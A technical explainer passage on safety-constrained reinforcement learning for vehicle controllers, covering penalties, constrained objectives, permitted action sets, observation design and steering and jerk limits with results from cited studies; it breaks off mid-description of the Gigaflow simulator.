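# Safety-constrained action sampling in reinforcement learning for vehicle control

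## How a vehicle controller learns by trial and error, and where it can be restricted

Safety-constrained action sampling is a method for training vehicle controllers by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. The program learns to drive by trying out steering, throttle and braking commands, but it can try only commands that respect the vehicle's physical limits and a safety rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning puts no limit on what the program may try, which does little harm in a board game but wastes time and causes damage in a car. The difficulty is to restrict the commands without ruling out good driving.

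### The learning loop

The learning program, called the agent, repeats the same cycle many times a second. It receives an observation, which covers only part of the state of the car and its surroundings. The state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as positions and speeds, the grip of the tyres, and what the driver in the next lane is about to do. The agent then sends the vehicle a command (usually called an "action" in the literature), such as an acceleration and a steering rate. The car moves for a fraction of a second, and the agent receives its next observation and a single number called the reward.

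Training adjusts the agent's policy, a rule that gives a probability distribution over commands for each observation. The agent draws its next command at random from that distribution. If it always sent the command with the best record so far, it would never find out whether another one works better. Trying other commands for this reason is called exploration.

Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, apply this loop to a one-tenth-scale racing car that receives a new command forty times a second. Each observation contains a laser scan of the track walls, condensed to 512 distances, and the car's speed, rate of turn and previous command. The agent receives the last four observations together, which gives it some record of motion. Tyre grip is also part of the state, but the agent never observes it directly.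 Each command consists of a steering angle and a target speed. The reward is 0.1 times the distance gained along the centre line, minus 0.001 times the change in steering angle, minus 5 for hitting a wall.

The formal version of the loop is a Markov decision process. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, r, \gamma)$:

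- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states $s$.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of commands $a$.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that command $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $r(s, a)$ is the reward for sending command $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and command, and on nothing earlier. When the agent receives an observation $o$ in place of the full state, as every real car does, the process is partially observable. The policy is then $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the neural network that computes it. The discounted sum of rewards over a drive is the return, and training looks for the weights that maximise its average:

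$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Many driving agents climb towards a higher $J$ by following the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after sending command $a$ in state $s$. $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$, averaged over the commands the policy might draw. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is positive when a command does better than average. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that command more probable. If the policy is a bell curve over steering angles with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the slope of $\log \pi$ with respect to $\mu$ is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. So when an angle to the right of the mean does better than average, the mean moves to the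 right.

Two algorithms that adjust a policy using value estimates dominate recent work on driving, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much the policy can change in one update. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old experience and adds a bonus for randomness.

### What random commands do to a car

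A car responds more slowly than a computer can send it instructions, so random steering commands that jitter left and right at every step mostly cancel out and have little effect on where the car goes. *Deep Deterministic Path Following* (2021) compares the vehicle to a low-pass filter and gives a remedy from earlier work, which is to use noise whose mean follows a slow wave so that the car takes different paths.

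Other commands are impossible, but a simulator that doesn't enforce the vehicle's physical limits executes them anyway. *KinematicRL* (2026) reports on a policy for a robot moving among pedestrians, trained without limits from the robot's dynamics. In the busiest environment, the policy passed almost half its test cases by using commands that the dynamics rule out, often to escape an imminent collision. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies in a simulator that allows a switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second. The policies exceeded the range of even aggressive human driving on more than a quarter of their steps, mostly in sideways jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). That range is a comfort limit, well within what a car can physically do. Still, an engineer can learn little from a collision record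 achieved this way about how the car would perform with people in it.

Some commands cause crashes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, counted collisions while agents learned to drive in a simulator. PPO had about 45,000 collisions in a million steps, and SAC had about 7,900. Their own method, with a person ready to take over, had about 32 in 50,000 steps. These are rates of roughly 45, 8 and 0.6 collisions per thousand steps. Starting with a competent controller can also reduce crashes. Trumpp and colleagues had their racing agent learn corrections to a conventional controller, and it hit the walls fewer than 1,500 times in 2.5 million steps, or fewer than 500 times with a more cautious controller. Agents that learned from scratch crashed far more often.

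None of these figures would be tolerable on a road. Li and colleagues also trained a real vehicle on a university campus, at ten commands a second. They describe its behaviour over the first 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, as highly random, with frequent human takeovers. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), an earlier experiment on a real car, notes a direct trade-off between the usefulness of exploration noise and the safety driver's comfort. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) are stricter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, arguing that even one failure is often too many on a safety-critical system, so learning must always satisfy the constraint.

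### Penalty, constrained objective, hard restriction

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks a rule. If $c(s,a)$ measures the violation, the agent trains on $r - w\,c$ for some fixed weight $w$. This needs no model of the vehicle or the traffic, but it guarantees nothing during training, because the agent has to commit violations to learn how they affect its reward. The PPO and SAC collisions that Li and colleagues counted happened even though the reward already deducted 5 points for each one. After training, violations are rarer, to a degree that depends on $w$. But as Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out, the best policy under a penalty still breaks a rule whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes.

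Choosing the collision penalty is difficult. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine published driving rewards to compare a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated how many kilometres per collision a car must average under each reward for driving to score higher than parking. For all nine, this distance was no greater than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, though one of the rewards was designed for a racing video game rather than real roads. Raising the penalty can also hinder learning. Early in training the agent crashes so often that a heavy penalty can teach it to stand still, and it then gathers no experience to improve from. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a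 small penalty weight and increasing it as the driving improves.

A constrained objective replaces the price with a budget. The agent maximises return subject to a limit $d$ on expected cost:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains step by step. The agent trains on $r - \lambda c$, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the measured cost exceeds $d$ and lowers it when the cost is below $d$. This is in effect a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically, so the designer doesn't have to guess $w$, but training remains about as exposed to unsafe actions as before. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement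 Learning* (2020) states that its algorithm of this type ensures safety only once it converges to a solution.

Even then the promise concerns an average. Suppose a crash costs 1, the budget is 0.01 and there is no discounting. A policy that crashes on one drive in a hundred complies perfectly. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this kind of limit from a much stricter one, under which the cost must stay below a threshold $\xi$ at every time step with probability one:

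$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi\big] = 1 \quad \text{for all } t$$

"Do not hit anyone" is naturally a constraint of the second type.

*Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2023) compares a simulated car trained with plain PPO to the same car trained with a Lagrangian version that penalised its speed within half a metre of an obstacle. The Lagrangian agent broke this rule less during training, but still broke it. In tests after training, it collided on 3.5% of tasks, against 3.75% for plain PPO, and kept an average minimum clearance of 0.67 metres, against 0.61. It reached the goal slightly less often (94.5% against 96.25%) because it sometimes stopped in front of an obstacle. The wider clearance is consistent with the rule, but the difference in collisions is too small to support a conclusion.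 *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing via Trajectory Guidance* (2026) applies the same method to vehicle dynamics. It defines an envelope of turning and sliding motions within which the car remains stable, and gives the agent a weighted penalty tied to that envelope. The penalty discourages the agent from leaving the envelope but does not prevent it from doing so.

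A hard restriction directly limits which commands the controller can select. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) defines the problem as maximising the expected return while selecting, at each time step, only from a set of commands that depends on the current state. The controller is therefore confined to allowed commands from the first step of training, when its policy is still close to random, and remains so after training as long as the restriction stays in place.

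Constraint satisfaction is "implicit" when no violating command can reach the vehicle, so the agent need not learn the constraint. Almost every driving agent already has a simple version of this. Trumpp and colleagues, for example, draw commands from a distribution with fixed bounds and scale those bounds to the car's steering range, so nobody has to penalise the agent for commanding the wheels to turn past their stops. State-dependent restrictions extend the idea to limits that change with speed and traffic. Because an agent trained under such a restriction never experiences a violation, it has no occasion to learn to avoid one, and an engineer who removes the restriction after training can't count on the policy to keep respecting it.

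A hard restriction requires knowing which commands to forbid before the agent tries them. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the vehicle and its surroundings. Between the soft and hard methods, they place another family that uses a probabilistic model to estimate how likely a command is to be safe. These methods occasionally allow an unsafe command.

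A hard restriction also guarantees compliance only with the rules its designers include. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues confined their agent to commands within the aggressive comfort range, violations of that range almost disappeared, but the share of cars reaching their goal fell from 98.7% to 96.9% and the share colliding rose from 0.5% to 1.7%. The restriction included no rule about other traffic, and it prevented the violent last-second swerves that the unrestricted agent had relied on.

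### The feasible, verified safe and permitted sets

The controller's commands therefore need two separate restrictions. The feasible set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{feas}}(s)$ contains the commands that respect the vehicle's kinodynamic constraints in state $s$, which are the limits its geometry and dynamics place on its motion, such as turning radius and tyre grip. Designers often add comfort limits. Engineers compute this set from a model of the vehicle alone, commonly a simplified one with a single wheel per axle.

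The verified safe set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{ver}}(s)$ contains the commands that a check on a model of the vehicle and the traffic has shown to be safe. It is usually smaller than the set of all safe commands, since the check may fail to clear some of them. Krasowski and colleagues allow this error but require that the check never clear a dangerous command. They also require that, until the drive ends, every cleared command lead only to states that have at least one cleared command. By induction, a car that starts in a state with a cleared command never runs out of safe options, provided the model is right.

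The permitted set is what remains for the agent, normally the overlap:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}}(s) = \mathcal{A}_{\text{feas}}(s) \cap \mathcal{A}_{\text{ver}}(s)$$

Suppose a controller chooses only a car's acceleration, which can range from −8 to +3 m/s². A lorry ahead is slowing, and only braking at 2 m/s² or harder passes the safety check, so the permitted range is −8 to −2 m/s². If the designer has also capped braking at 3 m/s² for comfort, the range narrows to −3 to −2 m/s². If the lorry then brakes sharply and the car must brake at 5 m/s² or harder to pass the check, no acceleration satisfies both limits, although the car could still stop in time. Designs therefore need a fallback manoeuvre, verified in advance, such as braking to a standstill, and in this case it must override the comfort limit.

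The restrictions enter the loop at different points:

```
state of the car and traffic
  → observation     designers narrow what the agent receives
  → policy          masking: only permitted commands can be drawn
  → command         replacement or projection: a permitted command
                    takes the place of a forbidden one
  → vehicle moves
  → reward          a penalty, fixed or self-adjusting, comes off here
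  → policy update, then back to the top with the new state
```

Where the restriction is applied affects the policy gradient, because the $\log \pi$ in the formula must come from the distribution that produced the command. Masking changes that distribution, so the formula must use the restricted distribution's probabilities. Replacement and projection do not change the distribution, so the vehicle may execute a command that the policy did not sample. The update must then use either the sampled command or the executed one, and the two choices train the agent differently.

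## Limiting what the agent observes

A designer can restrict a driving agent by limiting what it observes. This leaves every command available but reduces the number of situations for which the agent has to learn a response. Suppose an agent observes the distance and speed of five surrounding vehicles and sorts each quantity into 10 bins. Each vehicle has 10 × 10 = 100 possible readings, so five vehicles have $100^5 = 10^{10}$ possible combinations. An agent that observes only the vehicle ahead would have 100. At ten commands a second, an agent would need at least ten seconds to encounter all 100 combinations, and at least about 32 years to encounter all $10^{10}$.

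These counts overstate the practical gap. A neural network doesn't learn each combination separately, since what it learns about a gap of 30 metres carries over to 31, and real traffic never produces most of the combinations. Still, theoretical bounds on how much experience an agent needs grow with the number of situations, and the survey by Li and colleagues reports that compact observations make learning simpler and faster.

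### What each kind of narrowing discards

Agents commonly observe only the nearest vehicles. The agent in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) has six slots for neighbours within 200 metres: front, rear, and the front and rear on each side. Each slot holds a distance, a direction, a speed and a heading. With the car's own speed and heading, that makes 26 numbers. They leave out any vehicle beyond the nearest one in each slot, such as a car two ahead that has just started braking. They also leave out size, so a lorry and a motorcycle look alike to the agent.

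An empty slot filled with zeros could be mistaken for a vehicle at zero distance. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a flag that marks whether each vehicle exists. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also gives empty slots almost no weight inside the network.

Road-aligned coordinates replace the car's position on a map with its distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, as in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). The same bend in two towns then produces the same numbers, so the agent can apply experience from one to the other. The agent no longer observes its absolute location or, unless the designer adds it separately, the shape of the road ahead.

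An agent can observe a few scalars instead of images. Li and colleagues' survey finds that quantities such as speed, relative speed and gap are often enough for following another car. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on four 96-by-54-pixel colour images, or about 62,000 numbers per step. Scalars leave out whatever the designer didn't think to measure, such as brake lights or a wall that hides a side street. Images keep these details, but they don't give distances explicitly, and a single image doesn't give speeds.

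Range limits discard everything beyond a fixed distance. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) limits the agent's view to 50 metres and gives it no memory of earlier steps, to roughly match human limits. That range may be enough in a town, but on a motorway, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 56 metres to stop, so it would observe a stationary queue too late. *Policy Optimization to Learn Adaptive Motion Primitives in Path Planning* (Angulo, Panov and Yakovlev, 2022) uses a range of only 20 metres, with 39 laser beams around a car-like robot. But the robot never exceeds 4 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it can stop in under 2 metres.

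A local map divides the surroundings into cells. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, use a grid of 40 by 14 one-metre cells that reaches 30 metres ahead of a racing car and 10 metres behind. One layer marks the track boundaries and another marks a precomputed racing line. The grid omits detail finer than a metre and any track more than 30 metres ahead. At the trained agent's average speed of 43.5 m/s, the car covers those 30 metres in about 0.7 seconds. Braking at 12 m/s², the limit used for the racing line's speed profile, would slow it by only about 9 m/s over that distance, so a corner that requires a larger reduction appears on the map too late for the car to slow enough.

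Designs often combine several of these. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives each agent the 31 closest road users within 50 metres and up to 128 nearby road segments, all in coordinates centred on the car, for a total of 1,124 numbers. Some of the information that designers remove is redundant. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* removed about 90% of the points that describe the road, mostly along straight lines, and its agents could still reach their goals without crashing or leaving the road.

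### When different situations look the same

When a car in the next lane, 15 metres in front, begins to move over, the agent that observes only the vehicle ahead receives the same observation as if the next lane were empty. The observation doesn't change until the car enters the agent's lane. The two situations require different commands, but the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ depends only on $o$, so it must give the same distribution in both.

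Training then settles on whatever works best on average. Suppose that holding speed earns 1 if the next lane is empty and −20 if a car cuts in, while easing off earns 0.5 either way. If cut-ins make up a share $p$ of the moments that produce this observation, holding speed earns on average

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-20) = 1 - 21p.$$

Below about $p = 2.4\%$, the agent learns to hold its speed even though this sometimes causes crashes, and above that it learns to slow down every time, even beside an empty lane. More training doesn't help, because the observation doesn't include the neighbouring lanes. Adding the nearest vehicle ahead in each of those lanes helps. With 10 bins per quantity, this raises the number of combinations from 100 to a million, still far fewer than $10^{10}$.

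Formally, a partially observable Markov decision process adds a probability $O(o \mid s)$ of receiving observation $o$ in state $s$. An ideal agent would use all its past observations and commands to compute a belief, which is a probability for every state, and choose its next command from that belief. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, note that computing the best such policy is undecidable in general, even with a complete model. Practical agents approximate this belief with a stack of recent observations or a network with memory. This helps the agent account for a car that was visible a second ago and is now behind a van, but not for a car in the next lane if the agent never observes that lane.

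Partial observability can make a policy more cautious. Yin and colleagues took recorded moments in which a car approaches a blind corner that hides an oncoming vehicle, and let two trained policies take over from the same state. The camera policy approached more slowly than a policy with access to the simulator's exact data. At similar corners with nothing behind them, the camera policy was just as cautious, while the policy with exact data accelerated. The camera policy had in effect learned to slow down at every blind corner, which is the right response when the car can't tell what is round the corner.

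### Observing what determines the permitted set

Restricting commands makes a missing observation more damaging. Suppose the safety check allows only braking when a car is moving into the agent's lane. If the agent can't observe that car, the check will sometimes allow its request for gentle acceleration and sometimes replace it with braking. With masking, acceleration is sometimes removed from the available commands for a reason the agent can't observe. Either way, the agent has to learn from consequences that vary without any change in what it observes.

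The agent should therefore observe whatever determines its permitted set. Put formally, if two states $s$ and $s'$ produce the same observation, they should also have the same permitted set:

$$o(s) = o(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}}(s) = \mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}}(s')$$

One way to achieve this is to include the causes of the limits in the observation, such as the positions and speeds of all the vehicles that the safety check considers. Another way, which needs fewer inputs, is to include the limits themselves. If the agent controls only acceleration and its permitted set is a single interval, this adds two numbers. For comfort limits, Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a policy that observes the edges of its feasible set. But the limits describe only the present step. A car closing in from the side and a slow lorry ahead may impose the same limit now and very different ones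 a second later, so the agent still benefits from observing the causes.

Patel, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *DWA-RL*, build the whole observation out of feasible commands. Their vehicle is a small indoor robot that steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds, and a command is a pair of forward speed $v$ and turning speed $\omega$. At each step the program does the following:

1. It finds the speeds that the robot can reach within a short time $\Delta t$. From current speeds $v_a$ and $\omega_a$, with acceleration limits $\dot v_l$ and $\dot\omega_l$, these are $v \in [v_a - \dot v_l \Delta t,\; v_a + \dot v_l \Delta t]$ and $\omega \in [\omega_a - \dot\omega_l \Delta t,\; \omega_a + \dot\omega_l \Delta t]$.
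2. It takes $k$ values from each interval, which gives $k^2$ feasible commands.
3. It simulates each command and computes two costs. The obstacle cost is 40 for a collision and otherwise one divided by the distance to the nearest obstacle. The goal cost is 2.5 times the distance that would remain to the goal. The program repeats the obstacle calculation for each of the last $n$ laser scans, so the costs also reflect how obstacles have moved.
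4. It sorts the commands by their current total cost and passes the policy a table of size $k^2 \times n \times 4$, which holds the two speeds and the two costs.

The policy outputs a position in the sorted list. Every command in the list is within the robot's acceleration limits, so the policy can't choose an infeasible one, but it can still choose one that causes a collision because the program doesn't remove those from the list.

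In 50 trials per environment, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 54% of trials among a few pedestrians and 40% in a dense crowd. An earlier learned controller succeeded in 33% and 31%, and its turning speeds in the crowd were outside the attainable range 61% of the time. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the observation, because the reward and the network also changed. Patel and colleagues ran a more informative test by training a second version that received the sum of the two costs instead of each one separately. Its success rate was 36% rather than 54% among a few pedestrians, 82% rather than 100% in a course of static obstacles, and 36% rather than 42% in the crowd (a difference of only three trials). Summing the costs loses useful information, because a command that passes close to a person on the way to the goal can have the same total as one that leads safely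 away from both the person and the goal.

Training took under 20 hours, compared with six days for earlier methods that used camera or depth images in similar environments. However, the design depends on a short history, and the robot may freeze when an obstacle appears suddenly.

### Giving the safety check more information than the policy

A designer can also keep the policy's observation small and let the safety check use everything the sensors detect. The policy might observe only the vehicle ahead while the check tracks the neighbouring lanes too. When a car starts to cut in, the check removes the commands that would lead to a collision, even though the policy's observation has not changed.

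This can prevent the crash, as long as the check's model is right and the sensors have detected the car. But the agent itself still doesn't observe the car, so it can't ease off early, and the intervention tends to be late and harsh. The check also changes what the agent learns. If the check turns each crash in the example above into a hard stop worth 0 instead of −20, holding speed earns $1 - p$ on average. That is more than easing off earns unless cut-ins make up more than half of the cases, so the agent learns to hold speed and rely on the check.

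Carr and colleagues measured the separate effects of better information and a safety check in test environments with sparse rewards. A state estimator gave the agent the set of all states consistent with its history, and a shield allowed only commands after which the agent could still stay safe. Both require knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities. Agents with the estimator but no shield still made unsafe choices during training, and unshielded agents sometimes did so afterwards. The estimator narrows down where the agent may be, but doesn't show where a command could lead. The shield also sped up learning more than the estimator did.

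When Carr and colleagues gradually disabled the shield after training, their agents stayed safe. Their shield used the history of observations and commands, which an agent with memory can also use. The result may not carry over to the asymmetric design, because an agent can't learn to imitate a check that responds to a car the agent never observes.

The extra information can also leak into the policy. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a combat game in which the radius within which agents observe enemies was reduced to 5 but the shooting range stayed at 6. The list of available commands could then reveal an enemy the agent couldn't observe, because it included an attack on that enemy. A driving agent whose set of permitted actions shrinks would get a similar hint that something is nearby. That is useful if the real car's sensors can produce the same hint. In a simulator,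 though, the safety check may use the position of a car behind a building, and the agent can come to depend on a warning it won't receive on the road.

### Experiments that change only the observation

Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht (2023), in *Comparing deep reinforcement learning architectures for autonomous racing*, trained agents for a one-tenth-scale racing car with three different observations. Within each comparison, the agents had the same network size, reward and learning algorithm.

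| Design | What the agent observes | Simulated lap on the training track | Highest speed cap at which the real car finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning | 20 laser distances, 10 points on the centre line ahead, speed, steering angle | 37.9 s | 4 m/s |
| Trajectory tracking | 10 points on a precomputed racing line with target speeds, speed, steering angle | 36.1 s | 2 m/s |
| End to end | 20 laser distances from each of the last two scans, speed | 38.1 s | 5 m/s |

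The tracking agent's observation includes the ideal path but nothing about the walls. It was the fastest agent on the track where it trained, though its lead was close to the variation between runs, with only three training runs per design. On new tracks it was the worst by a wide margin. After training on one circuit, it finished fewer than 60% of laps on a second and fewer than 40% on a third, while the full planning agent finished nearly all of them.

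The end-to-end agent, the slowest in simulation, performed best on the real car in a corridor with one right-angled bend. Evans and colleagues traced much of this change to localisation. The planning and tracking agents need to know where the car is on a map, and on a real car that estimate arrives late. In the simulator, adding a delay of 240 milliseconds raised the average curvature of the tracking agent's path from 0.2 to 0.55 radians per metre, a sign of heavy swerving. At 320 milliseconds, the agent couldn't finish a lap. The full planning agent got only slightly worse, perhaps because it could also use the laser distances. The delay had no effect on the end-to-end agent, which doesn't use the car's location.

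An earlier racing design, *TC-Driver* (2022), also added points from a planned trajectory to the observation. Evans and colleagues credit it with better generalisation to new tracks, though their own tracking agent showed the opposite. But *TC-Driver* also changed the reward to penalise swerving away from the trajectory, so its comparison with an end-to-end agent doesn't isolate the effect of the changed observation.

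Yin and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on road driving. They trained three agents for 50 billion steps each, with the same learning method and similar network sizes. The first received exact data on the road and nearby road users, including those hidden from view. The second received the same data without other vehicles' speeds or the car's offset and angle relative to its lane. The third received only four camera images, which the simulator drew as simple coloured shapes. The researchers then tested all three on the artificial maps used for training and on road layouts recorded from real traffic.

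| Observation | Collision rate, training maps | Goals reached, training maps | Collision rate, recorded layouts | Off-road rate, recorded layouts | Goals completed, recorded layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact data | 0.043 | 15.4 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 72% |
| Reduced data | 0.037 | 12.8 | 0.029 | 0.143 | 59% |
| Cameras | 0.060 | 11.2 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 86% |

On the training maps, removing the speeds and lane measurements lowered the collision rate a little, but the agent also reached fewer goals and drove less far between infractions (27 km against 34 km). The camera agent collided more and ran red lights at a much higher rate (0.058 against 0.009). Yin and colleagues suggest that traffic lights cover too few pixels in such small images.

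On the recorded layouts, the camera agent did best on every measure. Both data-fed agents got worse at staying on the road, and the one with less data did worst, so observing less doesn't by itself explain the camera agent's advantage. Yin and colleagues attribute the advantage to the renderer, which draws both kinds of road in the same style, whereas lane spacing, speeds and similar quantities have different ranges on real roads. The experiment didn't test real photographs, which would vary far more than these drawings.

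### Inputs that mislead

An agent trained on accurate inputs can still learn to rely on information it would not have on a real road. Yin and colleagues deleted one nearby road user at a time from recorded scenes, about 88,000 deletions in all, and measured how much each deletion changed the probability of braking. For the camera agent, the change was smaller the more hidden the road user was, and zero when the road user was completely out of view. The agent with exact data still responded to road users that no sensor on the car could detect.

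More evidence comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy a driver's commands rather than to earn reward. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studies a student program that drives using cameras and laser sensors and copies an expert program with access to a simulator's exact data. The expert brakes for pedestrians that the student can't detect, so nothing in the student's data explains the braking. The researchers limited the expert to roughly what the student could observe and had it drive more cautiously in poor visibility. The student's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a set of long urban routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on short routes. The expert's score stayed the same.

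Nguyen and colleagues also found that the student learned a harmful shortcut from one of its own inputs, the next target point on its route. When the point lay in an adjacent lane, the student steered hard towards it and ignored traffic in between. Its training examples contained only driving along the route, where steering towards the target is nearly always right. A reinforcement learning agent would try the same shortcut, crash and lose reward. It might therefore unlearn the shortcut, so the result may not fully apply to such agents.

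The student's network had added the target point after processing the sensor data. A redesign kept the point but combined it with the sensor data earlier, which raised the score on the long routes from 34.1 to 40.7. Also supplying the previous and following target points raised that score to 42.1, a gain within the variation between training runs, and raised the score on the short routes from 87.3 to 89.3.

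## Limiting commands to what the vehicle can do

An agent can observe everything relevant and still request a turn that the car can't make. Turning the front wheels by 5 degrees is routine in a car park, but at motorway speed it would make the car skid. The set of feasible commands therefore has to change with the car's speed and steering.

### The bicycle model and the steering limit

Engineers usually compute this set from the kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one wheel per axle, both on the centre line, and assumes that the tyres never slide sideways. According to Rothenhäusler and colleagues, several widely used driving simulators share this model, and it follows real cars closely in everyday driving.

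The model tracks the position of the rear axle, the heading $\psi$, the speed $v$ and the steering angle $\delta$ of the front wheel. If a command consists of an acceleration $a$ and a steering rate $\dot\delta$, one time step of length $\Delta t$ has these effects:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \dot\delta_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \frac{v_t \tan\delta_{t+1}}{L}\,\Delta t$$

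Here $L$ is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The rear axle always moves in the direction of the heading.

A steering limit follows from the geometry. With the front wheel held at angle $\delta$, the car drives in a circle of some radius $R$. Lines drawn through the two wheels, at right angles to the direction each one rolls, meet at the centre of the circle. They form a right-angled triangle with the wheelbase, so $\tan\delta = L/R$. A car on this circle accelerates towards the centre at $v^2/R$, which equals $v^2 \tan\delta / L$. If this lateral acceleration must stay below $a_{\max}$, then

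$$|\delta| \le \arctan\!\left(\frac{L\,a_{\max}}{v^2}\right).$$

Because the speed is squared, the steering limit tightens quickly as the vehicle speeds up. For a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a lateral acceleration limit of 4 m/s², the largest steering angle is about 6.2 degrees at 10 m/s and 0.7 degrees at 30 m/s.

Limiting commands causes trouble when the agent chooses from a fixed grid of them, as it does in many simulators. Suppose the grid has 13 steering angles, spaced 5 degrees apart from −30 to +30. The designer can delete the angles that break the limit or clip them, moving each to the nearest allowed value.

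| Speed | Largest steering angle | Grid angles within the limit | Different angles left after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 23.4° | 9 | 11 |
| 10 m/s | 6.2° | 3 | 5 |
| 20 m/s | 1.5° | 1 | 3 |
| 30 m/s | 0.7° | 1 | 3 |

Above about 11 m/s (40 km/h), straight ahead is the only grid angle within the limit, so an agent with the other angles deleted couldn't steer at all. Clipping lets the agent steer, but six of its 13 commands now mean "as far left as allowed", six mean "as far right as allowed", and one means straight ahead. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this grid collapse. A finer fixed grid would help, but fitting 13 angles inside the limit at 30 m/s would take more than 500 angles across the full range.

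### Commanding an angle, a rate or a jerk

An agent that commands the steering angle directly can swing the wheels from full left to full right in one step. If it commands the steering rate instead, the angle has to pass through the values in between, although a high rate still turns the wheels violently. For the throttle and brakes, the agent can command jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, so that acceleration changes only gradually. The designer can then enforce a jerk limit simply by leaving larger jerks out of the action grid.

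The drawback is that each command has less effect at first. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, braking at 4 m/s² for one step reduces the speed by 0.4 m/s and leaves the car 2 centimetres behind where it would have been. A jerk of −4 m/s³ for one step brings the acceleration only to −0.4 m/s², so the speed drops by 0.02 m/s and the car ends up less than a millimetre behind.

This makes credit assignment harder, which means working out how much each earlier command contributed to a reward. If a crash occurs two seconds later, 20 commands have contributed to it. An acceleration command changes the speed once, by a fixed amount, whereas a jerk command changes the acceleration, which keeps changing the speed until a later command cancels it. The value of a jerk command therefore depends heavily on the commands that follow, which are partly random during training. In the policy gradient, the advantage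 $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ of any single command becomes small compared with the random variation in returns, so the agent needs more experience to estimate it.

Using jerk commands also makes exploration harder. Braking briefly takes one acceleration command but two opposite jerk commands at the right moments. The same jerk command also produces different motion depending on the car's current acceleration. For example, a jerk of +4 m/s³ makes a braking car brake less and an accelerating car accelerate harder.

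At constant speed and small steering angles, lateral acceleration is proportional to the steering angle, so lateral jerk is proportional to the steering rate. Replacing acceleration and steering-rate commands with jerk commands therefore adds an integration mainly to speed control.

### Gigaflow's twelve commands

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy on jerk commands at very large scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, uses self-play, in which one policy controls all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene. At each step an agent picks a longitudinal jerk of −15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ and a lateral jerk of −4, 0 or 4 m/s³, which makes 12 possible commands. The simulator then does the following:

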